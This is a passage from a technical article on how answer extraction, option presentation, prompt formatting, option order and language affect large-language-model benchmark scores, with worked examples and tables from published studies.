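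One error was in the clean-up code, which converted numbers to a standard form, so a key of "10" became "10.0". The code split responses at ordinary spaces but not at line breaks. When a model answered "10" and then started a new passage two lines down, the code treated "10", the line breaks and "Passage" as one piece of text, which it couldn't convert to a number. The response's "10" therefore didn't match the key's "10.0". A user had reported this happening with Mistral 7B on the first question in the dataset, in the discussion under Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023).

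The other fault was using a full stop as the stop string. A model that was writing "12.25" stopped at "12", and no model got a decimal answer right. Stronger models also had lower F1 because of extra words. After giving the answer, they imitated the few-shot examples by beginning another passage, and they stopped only at that passage's first full stop.

Hugging Face re-scored the saved responses using only the text before the first line break, and the DROP scores then correlated with the models' other results. But re-scoring couldn't restore digits that a model had never written. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples, and removed DROP instead. The harness had followed the official DROP code very closely, so reusing a benchmark's original scorer didn't prevent scoring errors. That code was written when most systems returned only an answer and didn't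 go on to write the next question.

Using a colon as a stop string also unfairly lowered the GSM8K scores of many wordy models, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*.

The second correction concerned MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult competition problems. Models had to end each answer with a fixed sentence that began "Final answer is" and closed with "I hope it is correct." In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes pointed out a large gap between the mathematics scores of base and instruction-tuned models. Hugging Face staff replied that the instruction-tuned models weren't following the format of the few-shot examples.

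In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the old checker with Math-Verify and re-scored all 3,751 models. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists answers that the old checker had mishandled, including these:

| Answer | Old checker | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| "Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars" | found nothing | 5 |
| 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, in the required sentence | read it as 0 | read the whole equation |
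| 0.333333, where the key is 1/3 | not equal | equal |
| k = 1, where the key is 1 | not equal | equal |

The average score rose by 4.66 points, or 61 problems. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, mainly because these models usually put their answers in LaTeX boxes, which the old extractor couldn't read. NVIDIA's AceMath models took the top places on MATH-Hard. On the overall leaderboard, the first four places stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

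The new scores still depend on choices about which answers to accept. Accepting 0.333333 for 1/3 is reasonable if the question allows rounding, but lenient if it asks for an exact value. In one row of Hugging Face's own list, Math-Verify parses `\boxed{41}` as 4, which is either a typo or an error in the new checker.

### Taking the options away

In all of these cases, a better scorer could raise or lower a score without any change in what the model wrote. Removing the options from a multiple-choice question changes the prompt, so the model has to produce an answer instead of recognizing one, and it can no longer use clues in the wrong options.

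In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how strong those clues are by training Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, 41% on MMLU-Pro and 87% on HellaSwag, or about 19%, 34% and 83% after correction for chance. The options give away the answer more often in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro has ten per question, probably because a language model wrote many of the added wrong ones. This shows that the clues exist, but a model that sees the whole question may not use them. Without the training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

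Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as a replacement. The tested model sees only the question and writes a free answer, and a second model, which has the key, decides whether the two mean the same. To compare scoring methods, they used Scott's π, a measure of agreement between two graders:

π = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two graders would agree if both marked answers as correct at random, at their average rate. If each grader marks 80% of answers as correct, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 90%, π is 0.69.

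The first test used Qwen2.5-7B on hard MATH problems, where a rule-based checker could determine whether each free-form answer was correct. The table shows how well other methods agreed with that checker.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 compares the free answer with the key | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B compares the free answer with the key | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judges the free answer without the key | 0.72 |
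| The tested model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Answer-text scoring | 0.07 |

Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but a π of only 0.43, so the two methods often credited the model for different questions. The software read the chosen letters correctly, so the 0.26 for multiple choice means that the model's choice of option was a poor guide to whether it could solve the problem unaided. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but had failed to produce the answer. Answer-text scoring did worst, perhaps because it gives the model no chance to work through the problem.

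For questions with answers in words, people graded 800 responses from four leading models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Qwen3-4B agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other, and larger matching models agreed equally well. The human graders also compared responses with the key, so the result supports using models to match responses to a key but doesn't show that the keys are correct. If a key is wrong, human and model graders will both reject a right answer.

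The result also seems to conflict with that of Jo and colleagues, whose Qwen3-32B judge had the same task but accepted only 3.1% of answers on TriviaQA. A model one-eighth the size did the job well for Chandak and colleagues, so the failure probably came from the judge's prompt or settings rather than a lack of ability. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether their matcher would wrongly accept answers that were vague or named several candidates.

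Hiding the options lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20 points, and the best model scored about 60% without them. It also changed the rankings on MMLU-Pro, where Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason fell, while several smaller commercial chat models rose. Testing without options cost no more to run than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they could see the options, often solving the problem first and then starting again if their result wasn't listed. But this method can't use questions that depend on their options, and removing those cut the datasets by more than half and shifted them towards science and mathematics.

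### How models use the options

Calculation problems allow a cleaner comparison because software can check whether a number falls within a stated tolerance. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 670 atmospheric science problems in two forms. The model either chose among four options or wrote a program that computed the answer.

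| Model | Options shown | Options shown, corrected for chance | Computed, within 5% of key | Computed, within 20% of key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 49.6% | 53.0% |

Accepting much less precise answers barely raised the computed scores, so rounding can't explain the gap. Wrong answer keys explain some of it. After Ran and colleagues removed 19 of the 67 problem templates for defects, computed accuracy rose by 6 to 18 points and option accuracy by only 2 to 6. Across six models, the chance-corrected gap shrank from 20–39 points to 12–27. Having to write a program could also lower weak models' scores, but on the researchers' own benchmark, strong models did about as well with code as without it.

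The responses show one way that options help. A model often computed the same wrong value with and without them, but when given options, it found that its value wasn't listed and chose the nearest one.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, looked for such effects in 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They define exploitation as the accuracy that options add beyond guessing. With k options, it is

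E = (accuracy with options − 1/k) − accuracy without options × (k − 1)/k

If a model scores 60% without options and guesses at random among four options on the remaining questions, it should score 70% with options. If it scores 90% instead, E, the excess over the expected score, is 20 points. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Choosing the nearest value accounted for only about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them.

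Part of that gap could come from grading errors. Raman and colleagues graded the free-form answers with fixed rules, and a rule that rejects a correct answer makes the options look more helpful than they are. It is also too strong to attribute the whole gap to models exploiting the options, since options can legitimately clarify the question.

A two-stage version of the test avoids the reading problem. The model first reasons without the options, then sees them and gives only a letter. Both conditions end in a letter, so the main difference is whether the model could reason about the options. Raman and colleagues also counted a question as right if either the free answer or the letter was right, and subtracted what each model could gain from the options alone. All but one of the models in this comparison still did better when they saw the options before reasoning. The advantage was larger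 for the Qwen3 reasoning models than for any model without a reasoning phase.

Raman and colleagues also replaced one option in each four-option question with "No other option is correct". It replaced the correct option in a quarter of the questions and a wrong option in the rest. When models reasoned before seeing the options, accuracy fell by 2 to 15 points for most of them. When the new option was correct, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model picked it 58% of the time and otherwise chose one of the wrong options.

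## Prompt format, few-shot examples and the order of options

Evaluators can also change a prompt while leaving the question and its options intact. Here is the mineral question from ARC-Challenge in two formats, with "[question text]" in place of the question itself:

```
Question: [question text]
A. luster
B. mass
C. weight
D. hardness
Answer:
```

```
Choose the correct option: 1, 2, 3 or 4.
QUESTION - [question text]
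(1) hardness || (2) luster || (3) mass || (4) weight
ANSWER -
```

The second prompt adds an instruction line, capitalizes the field names, and replaces colons with dashes and some line breaks with bars. It labels the options with numbers in brackets and moves the correct option from first place to second. If the prompt includes solved examples, evaluators also decide how many to use, which ones, in what order, and what to put between them. A student would hardly notice most of these changes, but each one alters the tokens the model receives and can change its answer.

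### Spaces, colons and capitals

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar that generates prompt formats differing only in separators, spacing, capitalization and list labels. They applied it to 53 tasks, 19 of them multiple-choice and the rest classification, and kept the instructions and solved examples fixed. For each task and model, they tried ten random formats and computed the spread between the highest and lowest accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for Llama 2 13B.

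The table lists four of their single changes, each on a different task. The software ranked the valid answers by probability, so it didn't have to extract an answer from a written response.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Remove the space after "input::" and "output::" | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| Change "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |
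| Change "Passage" and "Answer" to capitals | 37.2% | 44.1% |

Capitals lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another, so there is no rule for choosing a good format. These are extreme cases. Across all tasks, 11% of single format changes moved accuracy by five points or more under this scoring method.

Changing the prompt format can also reverse which of two models scores higher. When one of Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B led by at least two points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points with a different format. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

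In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates solved examples in MMLU prompts. Across 30 non-alphanumeric characters, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst separators was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. For GPT-4o it was 45.6 points, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". GPT-4o's average was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so its score with the question mark was about four standard deviations below average. Few evaluators would separate examples with question marks, and the line break, a common choice, was among the best separators overall.

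Small changes to the prompt can have little effect. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on MMLU and found that removing the subject name or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:" hardly changed their ranking. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed within 1.4 points of its usual score on MMLU and within 2.0 on ARC-Challenge when the options were labeled with lower-case letters, numbers or bracketed capitals.

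The type of task may explain part of this difference. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that moving the instruction away from the text to be classified lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points on two sets of short texts. The same change shifted accuracy on ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro by at most 6.3 points in either direction. Most of Sclar and colleagues' tasks were classification tasks, so their median may overstate the effect on exam questions.

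### The order of the solved examples

Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five solved examples in five different orders and tested it on the same 1,000 MMLU questions each time.

| Order of the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 35.8% |
| 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | 51.0% |
| 4, 3, 2, 5, 1 | 48.0% |
| 5, 2, 4, 1, 3 | 69.8% |
| 5, 3, 4, 1, 2 | 68.9% |

The standard error of each score is about 1.5 points, so random variation in which questions were chosen can't explain a gap of 34 points. The lowest score came from the examples' original order, the one an evaluator would most likely use.

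These results don't show how much example order matters on average. They cover only five of the 120 possible orders of five examples, and the two best differ only in the order of examples 2 and 3. If the five orders were a random sample, the average over all 120 could plausibly lie between about 37% and 73%. Another set of examples or another model could give a much smaller spread. Jo and colleagues measured 72.2% for Qwen3-8B on MMLU with letter scoring and no reasoning, so some of the lower scores here may reflect badly formatted answers.

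Su and colleagues cite earlier findings that the best order for one model often isn't the best for another, and that models become much less sensitive to order when the prompt contains hundreds of examples.

The content of the examples seems to matter less. When Alzahrani and colleagues used trivial questions or questions from other subjects as examples, accuracy changed slightly and the ranking stayed much the same. They also report that accuracy fell by 12 to 28 points when all five examples had the same correct letter, but they appear to compare scores on three hard subjects with scores on all of MMLU. On those three subjects, the small model phi-2 scored 37% to 42% with such examples and about 38% with no examples, so there may have been no real drop.

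### Preferred letters and preferred positions

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models for bias toward particular options, regardless of their content. They moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same position and measured accuracy again, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
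| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

Llama 30B trails GPT-3.5 Turbo by 14 points when the answer options are in their original order, but leads by 3 when every correct answer is moved to A. A model that always chose A would score 100% with that second ordering, so Llama 30B's higher score comes from a preference for A rather than extra knowledge. On 1,000 questions where each letter was correct equally often, Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%.

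A model that picks A too often might favor the letter itself or whichever option comes first. Zheng and colleagues measured this bias by grouping questions by correct letter and taking the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points. To separate the two explanations, they shuffled the labels, so that the first option might be C and the second A. This should have spread any preference for a position across the letters, but the bias fell only to 5.1. When they removed the labels and had the model write out its chosen option, the bias fell to 1.0. They concluded that the letters were the main cause.

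This conclusion is less certain for other models. Without labels, Llama 30B still had a pronounced bias, and Llama 2 70B's bias rose slightly. For open models, removing the labels also meant scoring the options' text, so two things changed at once. Alzahrani and colleagues repeated the shuffling test and called it inconclusive, because the change in bias varied widely between models.

The same study also tested how option order affects rankings. When the options in three MMLU subjects were shuffled, Yi-6B fell from third place to ninth of the 11 models, and Llama 2 13B Chat rose from ninth to fifth. The three subjects have only 300 questions in total, so each score has a standard error of nearly three points, and some of these moves could be due to chance. On the full benchmark, changes such as using unusual option symbols or scoring the answer text moved some models by up to eight places.

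Zheng and colleagues' correction, called PriDe, assumes that a letter's probability is the product of two factors:

P(letter) ∝ preference for the letter × belief in the option beside it

The software can estimate the model's preference for each letter without the answer key. It rotates the options of a few questions so that every option appears once beside every letter, then averages each letter's log-probability over the rotations. Each option contributes equally to every letter's average, so any remaining differences come from the letters. For the other questions, the software divides each letter's probability by the estimated preference for that letter.

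In the invented figures for the mineral question, A had a probability of 0.20, B 0.05, C 0.04 and D 0.11. Suppose the estimated preference is 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each of the others. Dividing each probability by the preference for that letter gives 0.50, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.55, so the choice changes from luster to hardness. The model loses a point that it had gained because of its preference for A. Over whole benchmarks, the correction changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, and the model had low confidence in most of the answers that changed.

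### Whether newer models are less sensitive

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested nine open instruction-tuned models from 2024 with ten prompts and had them write their answers. One prompt, which required a single-letter reply, lowered accuracy so much that the researchers excluded it. With the other nine, accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied by 1.3 to 15.2 points, depending on the model. Some prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and others didn't, so part of this range comes from the reasoning rather than the wording. Moving all the correct answers to each position in turn changed MMLU-Pro accuracy by 4 to 13.5 points.

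The researchers also computed a consistency rate, the share of pairs of runs in which a model gave the same answer to a question. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B had similar rates across prompts, 72% and 70.8%, although the newer model was 6.6 points more accurate. When the researchers repeated a single prompt with random sampling, Llama 3.1 8B had a consistency rate of 54.4%, although its accuracy varied by only 2.3 points.

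Karmakar and Chatterjee gave ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters the same 500 questions from each benchmark, using four prompts that didn't ask for reasoning. The median spread in accuracy across prompts was about 10 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on MMLU-Pro. By this measure, small models released in 2024 and 2025 are still sensitive to the choice of prompt.

Scores from stronger reasoning models seem to vary much less. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight such models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. The three prompts were a plain request for the answer, a description of an expert with a prescribed method, and an instruction to reply with only a letter.

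| Model | Lowest of three prompts | Highest | Original order | Shuffled options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.6 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 61.7 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.1 |

The top rows are weak evidence of robustness because a model that scores 98% has little room to vary. The bottom two rows are more informative because those models score well below 100%, and their overall accuracy still moved by at most 1.5 points. Shuffling the options changed whether they were right on 25% to 30% of the questions, about equally in each direction. Random sampling may account for much of that, since both models often gave different answers when Ku repeated a question unchanged.

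Model size does not reliably predict sensitivity to the prompt. On MMLU, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity was lower in larger models of the same series, in instruction-tuned models, and when the prompt included one solved example instead of none. But Karmakar and Chatterjee found no clear relationship between size and sensitivity among their ten models, and Su and colleagues found Llama 3.1 70B as sensitive to the separator as the 8B version.

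### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

A model can look sensitive to the prompt only because its answer is in a format that the scoring method doesn't recognize. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that this explains much of the reported sensitivity. They gave seven models 12 prompt templates and scored the answers both with conventional methods and with a language model as judge. For Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge, the conventional score, based on option probabilities, ranged from 25% to 90%. Its standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points for the judge's score.

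This comparison changes more than the scorer, because one method uses probabilities and the other uses a written answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee provide a cleaner test. One of their prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge, and their scorer accepted a response only if the response or its last line began with the correct letter. Five models averaged 14.2%. Searching the same responses for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised the average to 75.5%. Having the models add a final letter to their existing reasoning raised it to 80.8%, compared with 79.6% for the other prompts. The apparent drop in accuracy therefore came almost entirely from scoring.

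The token limit may also explain why DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by 56.8 points across Karmakar and Chatterjee's four ordinary prompts, the largest spread among their ten models. Karmakar and Chatterjee allowed only 32 tokens per answer, too few for a reasoning model unless the prompt happens to make it answer at once. In Ku's study, the same model's accuracy varied by 1.3 points, though the tests differ.

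Scoring doesn't explain everything, though. The preference for certain letters in Zheng and colleagues' tests affects which option the model selects, and in the SCORE results, moving the correct answer still matters when models write their answers. Hua and colleagues' human graders also found real changes when they read Gemma 2's answers, generated without random sampling, to 50 questions from each of several benchmarks under all 12 prompts. On ARC-Challenge, the model was right under every prompt or wrong under every prompt for 86% of the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the figure was 52%, so changing the prompt could change whether the answer was right on almost half of the questions. Average accuracy can stay stable because these changes partly cancel out, so the objection is much stronger for overall scores than for individual answers.

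### Remedies and their costs

Fixing the prompt, including the examples and their order, makes results reproducible without adding model runs. The OLMES standard does this with five hand-picked examples per benchmark. A fixed prompt can still favor some models, since Sclar and colleagues found that a format's effect on one model only weakly predicts its effect on another.

Averaging over option orders reduces the effect of a model's bias toward particular letters or positions. The software runs each question with its options in several orders, averages the probability of each option's content across those orders, and picks the option with the highest average. The compute needed for the 14,042 questions in MMLU compares as follows.

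| Method | Runs per question | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 14,042 |
| PriDe, rotating 5% of the questions | 1.15 | about 16,100 |
| All four rotations | 4 | 56,168 |
| All 24 orders | 24 | 337,008 |

With ten options, as in MMLU-Pro, there are ten rotations but more than 3.6 million orders. Reordering also breaks options such as "Both A and B", so Alzahrani and colleagues checked and edited the questions in their three subjects by hand before shuffling the options. PriDe takes little compute but needs the model's probabilities for the option letters. GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't provide these, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 sampled answers.

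Neither remedy deals with wording. Mizrahi and colleagues found in 2024 that paraphrasing the instructions changed models' scores and ranking, and they called for evaluations to use several prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) puts their study at more than 6.5 million evaluated instances, 20 models and 39 tasks. Testing ten prompts takes ten times as many runs as testing one, but FormatSpread, a search method from Sclar and colleagues, reduces the number of runs needed to find the best and worst formats. It tests many formats on small batches of questions, then uses most of its remaining runs on those that look best or worst. For a test with 2,500 questions and 320 formats, it could estimate the spread to within two points using 5% of the runs a full search would need.

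The range of scores depends on how many prompts the evaluator tried. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from ten formats to twenty would widen the range by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. The range from Su and colleagues' 30 separators is therefore not comparable with the range from nine SCORE prompts. A mean and standard deviation are useful alongside the extremes. Small tests also add noise. With Ku's three prompts, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B scored between 53.2% and 70.1% on a 77-question exam, but its range on the 1,037 questions was only 1.5 points.

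Reporting a separate range for each model can also hide a clear difference between two models. If one scores 60%, 65% and 70% with three prompts and the other scores 63%, 68% and 73% with the same prompts, their ranges overlap, although the second model leads by three points on every prompt. Evaluators can avoid this by giving both models the same prompts and reporting the difference for each prompt. Sclar and colleagues add that a developer who will use only one prompt may not need a range.

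## The language of the questions and the prompt

Moving a benchmark into another language changes several things. Someone has to translate the questions or write new ones. The instruction and the word "Answer:" may stay in English, and the options may be labeled with Latin letters or those of another script. The model may reply in English, in the language of the question or in a mix of both. Any of these can lower a model's score even when the model knows the answer.

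### Translated questions

Developers have translated MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag into many languages. MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU, covers all 57 subjects in 14 languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba (EvalScope, *MMMLU*). A question about US law still tests knowledge of US law after it is translated into Swahili. For this reason, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) classes MMMLU and two similar sets, Global MMLU and MMLU-ProX, as US-centric.

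A translation error can also make the answer key wrong. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, checked MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. The German version omitted the "not" from a question about how many girls are not in the girl scouts. In another problem, the price of an orange changed from "5 less" than that of a watermelon to "5 times less". A model that reads the German correctly gives an answer that doesn't match the key.

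HellaSwag is especially hard to translate because its endings often continue an unfinished sentence. In English, the context can stop at "Moments later, he" and each ending can start with a verb. Spanish usually omits the pronoun, and Japanese puts the verb last, so the same split can produce unnatural text, which may lower the probability a model assigns to the correct ending. The translated part of *Global PIQA* avoids this problem by using only complete questions with complete answers.

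Even a careful translation can lose some distinctions. *Global PIQA* dropped a question about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of its language varieties use the same verb for both. Some translations are also badly done. *XNLI in Chinese is basically corrupted*, by ZhangRC, showed that a Chinese version of XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, had spaces between words, untranslated English and sentences that made no sense to a native speaker.

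### Reading replies in other languages

An extractor that searches for "Answer:" misses the equally clear German reply "Antwort: A". To avoid this, NVIDIA's library tries about 40 patterns, one for each way of introducing the answer in the languages of MMMLU. It also converts Arabic and Bengali letters, and the wide Latin letters sometimes used in Japanese, to A, B, C or D. The table shows what the library's English pattern and its full list find in invented replies to the mineral question, where the correct answer is A, luster.

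| Language | Reply | English pattern | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Antwort: A | nothing | "A", right |
| Arabic, letter | الإجابة: أ | nothing | "A", right |
| Arabic, same letter without its upper mark | الإجابة: ا | nothing | "ا", wrong |
| Arabic, the word for luster | الإجابة: بريق | nothing | "B", wrong |
| Bengali, usual first exam label | উত্তর: ক | nothing | nothing |
| Russian | Ответ: A | nothing | nothing |

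The Arabic errors arise because the pattern accepts a range of 13 characters but the code converts only four of them. The Arabic word for luster begins with the letter that the code converts to B. Bengali exams usually label their options ক, খ, গ and ঘ, but the code expects four other letters. The list has no entry for Russian, which isn't one of MMMLU's languages, so anyone who reused the code on a Russian test would have to add one. Russian labels are usually А, Б, В and Г, and the third can be mistaken for a Latin B because the two look identical.

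Evaluators differ on whether to translate the labels and the instruction. Stanford CRFM's evaluation suite *HELM Arabic* (2025) uses Arabic letters for the options. These look natural to an Arabic reader but may make letter scoring harder for a model that has mostly seen A to D. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that models given the labels Q, Z, R and X first favored A to D internally. *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that MMMLU's original instruction is in English. That study used translated instructions, and its Swahili prompt gives both "Answer: A" and "Jibu: A" as acceptable formats. It also let a model try again up to three times when the extractor found no answer, which reduces format failures but gives extra attempts to models that format their answers badly.

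Models also follow format instructions less reliably in some languages. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a set of translated mathematics problems, models put their answers in the requested LaTeX box 94.5% of the time in German and 77.1% in Marathi. At these rates, if an extractor accepted only boxed answers, a model that solved every problem would score about 17 points lower in Marathi than in German.

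The loss can be much smaller on multiple-choice tests. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) extracted answers from 345,600 MMMLU responses and found no option in only 1.5% of them. That share ranged from 0.9% to 2.3% across question languages, and it varied even less across the languages in which the models were asked to reply. The extractor looked for an option letter near punctuation or alone on the first line, so it didn't rely on a translation of the word "Answer". In *Macaron* (2026), a multilingual reasoning benchmark, extraction errors lowered the worst-affected model's score by 1.27 points and didn't change most models' scores.

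Patterns extract fewer answers when they don't fit the wording of the replies. *MEENA (PersianMMMU)* (2025), a set of Persian exam questions with images, used patterns for phrases such as "The correct answer is option 2". They matched only about half of the responses, so GPT-4o mini was used to extract the answers from the rest. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) also searches for each language's version of "the answer is" first and uses a model as a backup.

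These studies don't establish how much the language of the instruction matters. An instruction in a language the model handles poorly could worsen its reasoning as well as the format of its answer. Measuring this effect would require keeping the questions the same and changing only the language of the instruction.

### How much one number extractor cost

Peter and colleagues measured the effects of extraction and translation separately on MGSM. The original extractor, from the data science site Kaggle, searched for each language's word for "Answer" and took the last number after it. It then deleted commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point. This suits English, but many other languages use the two marks the other way round. A reply of "2.000", meaning two thousand, became 2, and "18,00" became 1800.

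The new extractor took the last number anywhere in the response, handled the other number formats and converted Bengali digits. A model that writes ১৮ has given the answer 18, but the two are different strings. The researchers also corrected the questions, and scored 11 models with each combination of old and new extractor and questions. The table gives five of the results, with each model's English score after both changes.

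| Model and language | Original | New extractor only | Corrected questions only | Both | English, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5, German | 93.6 | 93.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano, Telugu | 78.8 | 81.2 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 97.6 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 99.6 |

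The new extractor alone raised Gemma's Bengali score by 41 points. A reader who saw only the original score might conclude that the model couldn't do arithmetic in Bengali. In French, the new extractor changed scores by 0 to 10 points depending on the model, so the original extractor had also distorted comparisons between models. In German, the new extractor didn't change the score of any of the 11 models, but correcting the questions added 4.8 to 6.8 points.

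The gains from corrected questions call for more caution. The researchers looked for errors among the questions that most strong models got wrong, retranslated those with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and repeated or reworded them if models still failed. This finds real mistakes, but it also tends to remove questions that are hard for some other reason. The gap therefore nearly disappears for the strongest models partly because of how the researchers chose what to fix, a problem that doesn't affect the extractor results.

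Some gaps remain after both changes. GPT OSS 20B scores 18 points lower in Swahili than in English, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 99.2% on the same Swahili questions with the same extractor. The questions and the number format can't easily explain this gap, so it is probably a real weakness of GPT OSS 20B.

### Length corrections across scripts

Answer-text scoring doesn't need an extractor, but scripts can affect how it ranks the options. UTF-8, the standard text encoding, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Russian or Arabic letter, and three for a Hindi, Thai or Chinese character. When every option is in the same script, dividing by bytes usually gives the same ranking as dividing by characters, because the byte count is a multiple of the character count. The rankings can differ when the options mix scripts, as they often do in science questions with formulas, numbers or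 foreign names.

Suppose a question in Russian asks which substance is a metal, and two of the options are "железо" (iron) and "NaCl". The log-probabilities and token counts below are invented.

| | железо | NaCl | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −6.6 | −4.0 | NaCl |
| Per token (3 and 2) | −2.20 | −2.00 | NaCl |
| Per character (6 and 4) | −1.10 | −1.00 | NaCl |
| Per byte (12 and 4) | −0.55 | −1.00 | железо |

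Dividing by bytes gives the right answer here only because it favors the Russian word. If "NaCl" were correct, the model would lose a point for the same reason. When the log-probability is divided by the number of tokens instead, the choice depends on the tokenizer. If the tokenizer split "железо" into four pieces and the total log-probability stayed the same, the word would score −1.65 and win.

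Tokenizers differ far more in other languages than in English. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, a multilingual training dataset, counted the average number of tokens per word in Wikipedia text:

| Tokenizer | English | French | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v3 | 1.45 | 1.69 | 2.42 | 4.76 | 4.99 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.47 | 1.76 | 2.50 | 2.23 | 3.98 |
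| Llama 3 | 1.40 | 1.73 | 2.34 | 2.32 | 2.71 |
| Gemma | 1.31 | 1.50 | 2.05 | 2.19 | 2.22 |

Differences in tokenization between languages also matter for written answers. With the Qwen2.5 tokenizer, a limit of 256 tokens allows about 174 words of English but only 64 of Hindi. A limit that rarely cuts off English responses can cut off many Hindi ones, and the lost answers will make the model look worse at Hindi than it is.

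Bits per byte has a similar problem when researchers compare languages. If a model gives both "iron" and "железо" a probability of 1/64, each word takes 6 bits to encode. The English word has 4 bytes and the Russian one has 12, so the scores are 1.5 and 0.5 bits per byte. The Russian result looks three times better even though the probabilities are equal. Bits per byte can still show progress within one language.

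### Choosing a method for each language

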